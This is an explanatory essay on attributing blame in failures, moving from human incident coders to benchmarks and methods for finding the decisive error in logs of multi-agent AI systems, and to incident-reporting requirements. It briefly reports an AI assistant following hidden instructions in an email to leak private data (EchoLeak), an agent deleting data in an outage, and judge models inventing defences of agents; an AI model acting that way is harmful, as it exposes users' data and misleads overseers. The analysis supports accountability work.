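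A form's explanatory notes may also make a difference. Avery repeated his bail study with 80 people and told half of them about research showing that handovers put the person who takes over at a disadvantage. The average was 38.3 among those who weren't told, close to the first result, and 49.4 among those who were, almost an equal split. The second group was told clearly that handovers set people up to fail, so they may simply have given the answer this suggested. A hospital could add a more neutral note to its incident form, but it might not work as well.

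### A test for incident coders

The experiments by Awad and Levine, Avery, Carro and Lagnado, and Nguyen and colleagues tested members of the public, not trained accident investigators or incident coders. Participants read a few paragraphs in which the researchers had already settled the facts. Investigators have to establish the facts themselves and have learned to look for latent conditions. Incident coders also have some training, but their short summaries and one-box forms make their task more like the experiments. If all coders shared a tendency to blame people, tests of agreement between them would not reveal it.

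A direct test would give coders the same incident file with only the order of the failures changed. The failures must make sense in either order, which rules out a wrong recommendation and its approval. Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug because its rate was set too high, and its alarm stays silent because the alarm limit was also set too high. Both errors were necessary, and either could have come first. In one version, a nurse sets the rate at 9:10 and software sets the alarm limit at 9:40. In another, the times are reversed. Two more versions have the nurse set the alarm limit and the software set the rate, because coders may see the wrong rate as the main cause no matter who set it.

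Each coder would receive one version, mixed in with ordinary files, and would enter either "person" or "software" as the main cause. The possible tendencies lead to different results:

| If coders tend to blame | Person fails first, software last | Software fails first, person last |
|---|---|---|
| The last actor | Software | Person |
| The first to fail | Person | Software |
| The human | Person | Person |

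The habits of blaming the last actor and blaming the human produce different entries in the first column but the same entry in the second, which describes most oversight loops. Researchers would need about 93 coders for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 70% in the share who name the person. Few organisations employ that many, but members of a smaller group could each code several such files.

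The coders would need instructions to pick the "main cause", as in MIT's scheme. If they were instructed to pick the last failure, a change in their answers would only show that they had followed the instructions. Another group could use a form that accepts several causes, to see whether the effect of order disappears when coders don't have to choose just one. Researchers could also run the test on thousands of files at little cost, using the language models that now classify incidents for some databases.

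## Finding the decisive error in the logs of AI agents

Incident coders usually work from a short summary, so they have to guess how a failure developed. AI agents, by contrast, can leave a complete log of every instruction they received, every tool they used and every message they passed on, in order. An investigator can trace a failure back through such a log to the **decisive error**, the earliest step in a failed run that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how well experts and software can find this error.

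### The earliest correction that would have worked

Take a failed run with steps 1 to *T*. For each step *t*, imagine replacing what the agent did with the right action and letting the run continue from there. Let *D* be the set of steps for which this would have led to success:

*D* = {*t* : the run succeeds if step *t* alone is corrected}

The decisive error is the earliest member of this set, min *D*, and the responsible agent is whichever one acted at that step.

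In an invented example, a shop asks three AI agents for the average delivery time of its March orders. The file lists 1,000 orders. Customers cancelled 100 of them, and the file gives those a delivery time of zero days. The other 900 took five days on average.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it save the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the average over delivered orders, but gives the wrong file name | No |
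| 2 | Coder | Finds the right file anyway | Nothing to correct |
| 3 | Coder | Averages all 1,000 orders and gets 4.5 days | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the answer because the program ran without errors, without comparing it with the request | Yes |

Here *D* contains steps 3 and 4, so the decisive error is the coder's average. A last-actor rule would blame the checker, and a first-failure rule would blame the planner for a wrong file name that did no harm. Looking for the decisive error avoids both results, but somebody has to work out what would have happened after each correction.

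### How often software finds it

Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts read the logs, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. Automated methods identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the right step in at most 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because a run usually has only a few agents but may have dozens of steps.

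Newer language models have helped only a little. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for three more recent models using one of the 2025 methods, in which a model reads the log step by step. They named the right agent in 41–47% of the runs and the right step in 22–27%. They came within three steps of the right one in about 60%, but this is of limited use because many of these runs have fewer than ten steps.

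Training a model specifically for this task has helped more. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures that its developers generated by rerunning failed runs with changes and by planting faults. It beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

More complete logs also make the decisive error much easier to find. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete logs, including each agent's inputs, its settings and the design of the system. An AI agent that could search these logs found the right step in 30% of the runs, but in only 17% when the researchers hid the inputs, settings and design.

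*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest results. Its software counts words and short strings of letters in each step instead of using a language model to judge the log. It learns from pairs of steps in the same run, one with the decisive error and one without.

| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best original result, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
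| Who&When | Step-by-step reading with newer models (*DeFA*) | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| Complete logs | Agent that searches the log (Chen and colleagues) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete logs | The same, with reruns (Chen and colleagues) | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Complete logs | Word and letter counts (Duan and colleagues) | – | 27.1% |
| Shorter Who&When runs | Word and letter counts (Duan and colleagues) | – | 37.5% |
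| Planted errors | Word and letter counts (Duan and colleagues) | – | 90.9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, partly because Chen and colleagues' software was also given the correct answer to each task. Without the answers, the agent that searched the log found the right step in 26.1% of the runs, or 27.6% with reruns, about the same as Duan and colleagues' much simpler method.

A short list of likely steps may be more useful than a single answer. In the shorter Who&When runs, Duan and colleagues ranked the right step in their top three in 78% of cases, compared with 35% for a random ranking. A developer could check three steps by hand, but an incident database that recorded only the top-ranked step would be wrong more than half the time.

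### Planted errors are easier to find

The 90.9% in the last row comes from a different kind of failure. To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, then planted an error. They made 12,326 failed runs this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure. Each run's label is reliable because the researchers know where they put the error and that it changed the result.

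But planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in these logs, their software still found the right step in 87% of the runs, so it can't have depended much on understanding the task. On agent systems that it had not seen in training, it found the right step in 49.0% of all runs, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have got right by always choosing the last step. The descriptive data that come with such benchmarks can also reveal where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove information that did so.

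Always choosing the last step works much less well on natural failures. It was right in 2.3% of the runs with complete logs and 0.8% of the shorter Who&When runs, while choosing at random was right in 8.7% and 11.9%. This is strong evidence against assuming that a run went wrong at its last step, but weaker evidence against the last-actor rule, which looks for the last *failure*. In many runs, the last step may only be an agent submitting an answer that was already wrong.

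The position of decisive errors varies between datasets, so always choosing an early step would not work either. Decisive errors tend to come early in the Who&When logs, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026). In the 486 failures from customer service and programming tasks that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes, they often come in the middle or later, after the agent has gathered information for many steps.

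Sometimes no agent made the decisive error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Software that must always name a step would have blamed an agent in those 12. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes an automated judge that decides whether the agent or a faulty task was to blame. When the judge could run code and tests, its agreement with people was 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker models blamed the task too often and invented plausible defences of the agent.

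### What a rerun can prove

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but much of this software estimates that from the log without trying the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log isn't enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only that error, and let the agent continue.

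Even then, a single rerun proves little, because agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose the coder in the shop example correctly leaves out cancelled orders in 30% of its attempts, whatever file name the planner gives, and the checker never notices a mistake. An investigator corrects the file name and reruns everything after it. The new run has a 30% chance of succeeding by luck, and if it does, the investigator names the planner's harmless slip as the decisive error. If a longer run had five such slips and the investigator tested each one once, the chance of at least one lucky success would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Since the rule picks the earliest correction that works, luck will tend to move the blame towards the beginning of the run.

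The remedy is to rerun the corrected and uncorrected versions many times and compare their success rates. Correcting the file name would not change the success rate, while correcting the average would raise it greatly. This comparison measures each correction's effect on the chance of success, so the decisive error may no longer be a single step. For example, a vague instruction from the planner might raise the chance of failure by 20 percentage points, and the coder's choice of method might raise it by 50.

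Restoring a system exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored copies from the saved files and gave each the same sequence of actions as the original run. The copies behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. The saved files did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

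The copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. However, their differences from the original never changed the final grade, and the test used a fixed program in place of a language model. The test shows that a copy can look faithful and still be wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this leads investigators to blame the wrong step. An exact rerun may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers.

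A correction also has to undo the effects of the error. If an agent deleted a database at step 10, an investigator who removes the deletion from the log but leaves the database missing tests a situation that could never have occurred. In a real incident, the agent may have sent emails or spent money, and nobody can restore everything to how it was before. Chen and colleagues' reruns in test environments raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

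### Excusing the checker

In the shop example, the run could still have succeeded after the coder's mistake, because the checker's job was to catch it. If the shop blames only the coder, it could fix the way the coder handles cancelled orders and still have a checker that approves any program that runs.

Chen and colleagues therefore look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake and misses it, they attribute the failure to that agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) similarly defines the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes unrecoverable. Under these definitions, the decisive error in the shop example is the checker's approval at step 4, not the average at step 3. Two researchers who agree on every fact in the log could still name different agents, so accuracy figures from benchmarks with different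 definitions don't measure quite the same skill.

Each definition has a drawback when people count the results. In the hospital example, the earliest-correction definition would assign 100 of the 119 harms to the AI, as the first-failure rule does, while the point-of-no-return definition would assign all 119 to the pharmacists, as the last-actor rule does. The point-of-no-return definition is sensible for a developer who wants to know whether the checker works, but it makes a system look worse at checking simply because the system has a checker.

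An investigator can avoid the choice by recording all of *D* and noting which agents had the job of catching errors. The shop's record would then list the average and the approval. But *D* can also be empty. If the coder had included the cancelled orders and also used figures for the wrong month, correcting either mistake alone would still give a wrong answer. Unless a checker could have caught both, the run would have no decisive error. Researchers often avoid such cases. The training data described in *CoEvo-RSI*, for example, includes only runs with a single error.

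### Rules for deciding where a failure began

People who classify failures from written reports can't rerun anything, so they need a simpler rule. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, developed one for 1,196 failures from discussions on the software site GitHub and 397 from research papers. If there is evidence of where the defect entered the process, coders record that stage. Otherwise they record the first visible sign. If the evidence shows that an agent misunderstood the goal and later gave a wrong answer, coders record a failure of understanding, even if users noticed only the answer.

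A separate label describes where responsibility mainly lies. A failure is "agentic" if the agent called a tool with an invented argument, and "non-agentic" if the request was valid but the tool was out of service. It may be "mixed" if the tool sent back a malformed reply and the agent failed to check it. When two people independently coded 150 of the GitHub failures, their agreement on this label was 0.71.

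Li and colleagues labelled 51.7% of the GitHub failures agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. The mixed figure is an unreliable measure of how often agents and their surroundings fail together, because the researchers split each discussion into episodes with a single fault before labelling them. A malformed reply and a missing check could become two episodes, one agentic and one non-agentic, and the totals would omit the connection between them. The mixed label also covers cases in which the evidence doesn't favour either side, so it combines shared failures with unexplained ones.

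Experts also disagree about the logs themselves. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The specialists had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One might expect an agent to search the web before writing any code, while another would accept code first. If they disagree in this way about the correct action, the definition of a decisive error can't settle the matter, because applying it requires already knowing the correct action.

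Agreement is better when annotators look for one critical error. At least two of three annotators chose the same one in 98.2% of the customer service runs described in *TRAJDEBUG* and 91.9% of the programming runs, though this is an easier standard than having all three agree. In Chen and colleagues' first round of annotation, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The figure for the step is just below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Some of the software's apparent mistakes may therefore be answers that another expert would have accepted. Ranking steps by how many experts or models mark them, as In and colleagues recommend, keeps the disagreement visible.

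### When one of the actors is a person

All of these benchmarks study AI agents. If a person approves an agent's work, the log may record only that person's click. The click looks the same whether the reviewer read everything and misjudged it, read a summary that left out the problem, or read nothing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that the record of a code review may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions, and that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence.

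The test for decisive errors handles approval steps badly. If nothing can happen without approval, replacing an approval with a refusal prevents the harm every time. The reviewer's step therefore always belongs to *D*, even if nobody looking at the reviewer's screen could have known anything was wrong. A pharmacist who can't see the patient's weight, for example, could identify the "correct" action only in hindsight. A fairer correction would replace the approval with what a careful reviewer would have done with the same information and time.

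We can't replay a person's decision from an earlier state, so the closest substitute is to show the same screen to other reviewers who don't know the outcome. This is a practical version of Johnston's substitution test. If 16 out of 20 approve the dose, the screen or the workload explains more than the original pharmacist's carelessness does. The reviewers need to see the case mixed in with ordinary ones, because people who expect an error look harder for it.

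Logs also contain more about an agent's reasons than about a human reviewer's. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can search it for a false assumption. This reasoning doesn't always match what actually determined the action, but a reviewer's click is recorded with no reasoning. An investigator may therefore be able to explain in detail how a confusing instruction or a faulty tool led to the agent's mistake, but have no explanation for the person's mistake, which is then easy to call carelessness.

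Companies could record what the reviewer's screen displayed, which details the reviewer opened, how long the screen was open, and how many other requests were waiting. These records are only indirect evidence of attention. In the Tempe case, a camera showed when Vasquez looked down but not what was on her phone. Detailed monitoring is also unpleasant for employees, who may reasonably fear being disciplined because of it. A hospital could reduce that problem by recording more about the screen than about the pharmacist. A saved copy of the screen would show whether the weight was visible without tracking her eyes.

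### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need in order to explain an incident. They divide the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the agent's training and its standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misinterpreting an input, are closest to the harm, though the authors use the term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. They treat the three kinds of cause as a chain, so an investigator who finds a cognitive error would next ask what made it likely.

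They recommend keeping three types of evidence:

- **Activity logs** cover all the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including instructions, web pages, written reasoning, actions and times.
- **System documentation and access** include the exact version, its settings, a history of changes and, for serious cases, access to the model so that investigators can reconstruct the incident.
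- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after its use.

The EchoLeak vulnerability shows why public information isn't enough. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. From the public descriptions, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software's filters had failed, but not whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes. For the Kiro outage, the agent's logs could show whether it asked for approval before deleting anything and whether anyone gave it.

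Ezell and colleagues' list contains much less about people. It includes what users typed, but not what a reviewer saw before approving an action. Sidhu and colleagues would fill part of this gap by preserving records of who oversaw the system, how approvals worked and when staff had to refer a problem to someone more senior.

Logs contain private information, so companies have good reasons to delete them. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its usage policies. It had agreements with some customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a standard period that a company can extend after an incident, with longer storage for risky uses such as financial decisions. The extension helps only if somebody notices the incident before the logs are deleted.

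European rules are starting to require explanations of this kind. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act sets a deadline of 2 days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. A separate code of practice gives more detail for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, would have companies that signed report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", along with a root cause analysis describing the AI's outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". The final code, published in July 2025, also calls for both.

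This wording is better than a single-cause field because, despite the singular "root cause", it leaves room for several factors and for events long before the harm. But when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how companies should carry out the analysis. A company could look for the earliest correction, the point of no return or the last failure, and each could produce a different answer from the same log. The analysis also centres on the model's outputs, and the company that made the model may know little about what happened afterwards. If a hospital built its dosing system on such a model, the hospital, not the model company, would have the record of what the pharmacist saw.
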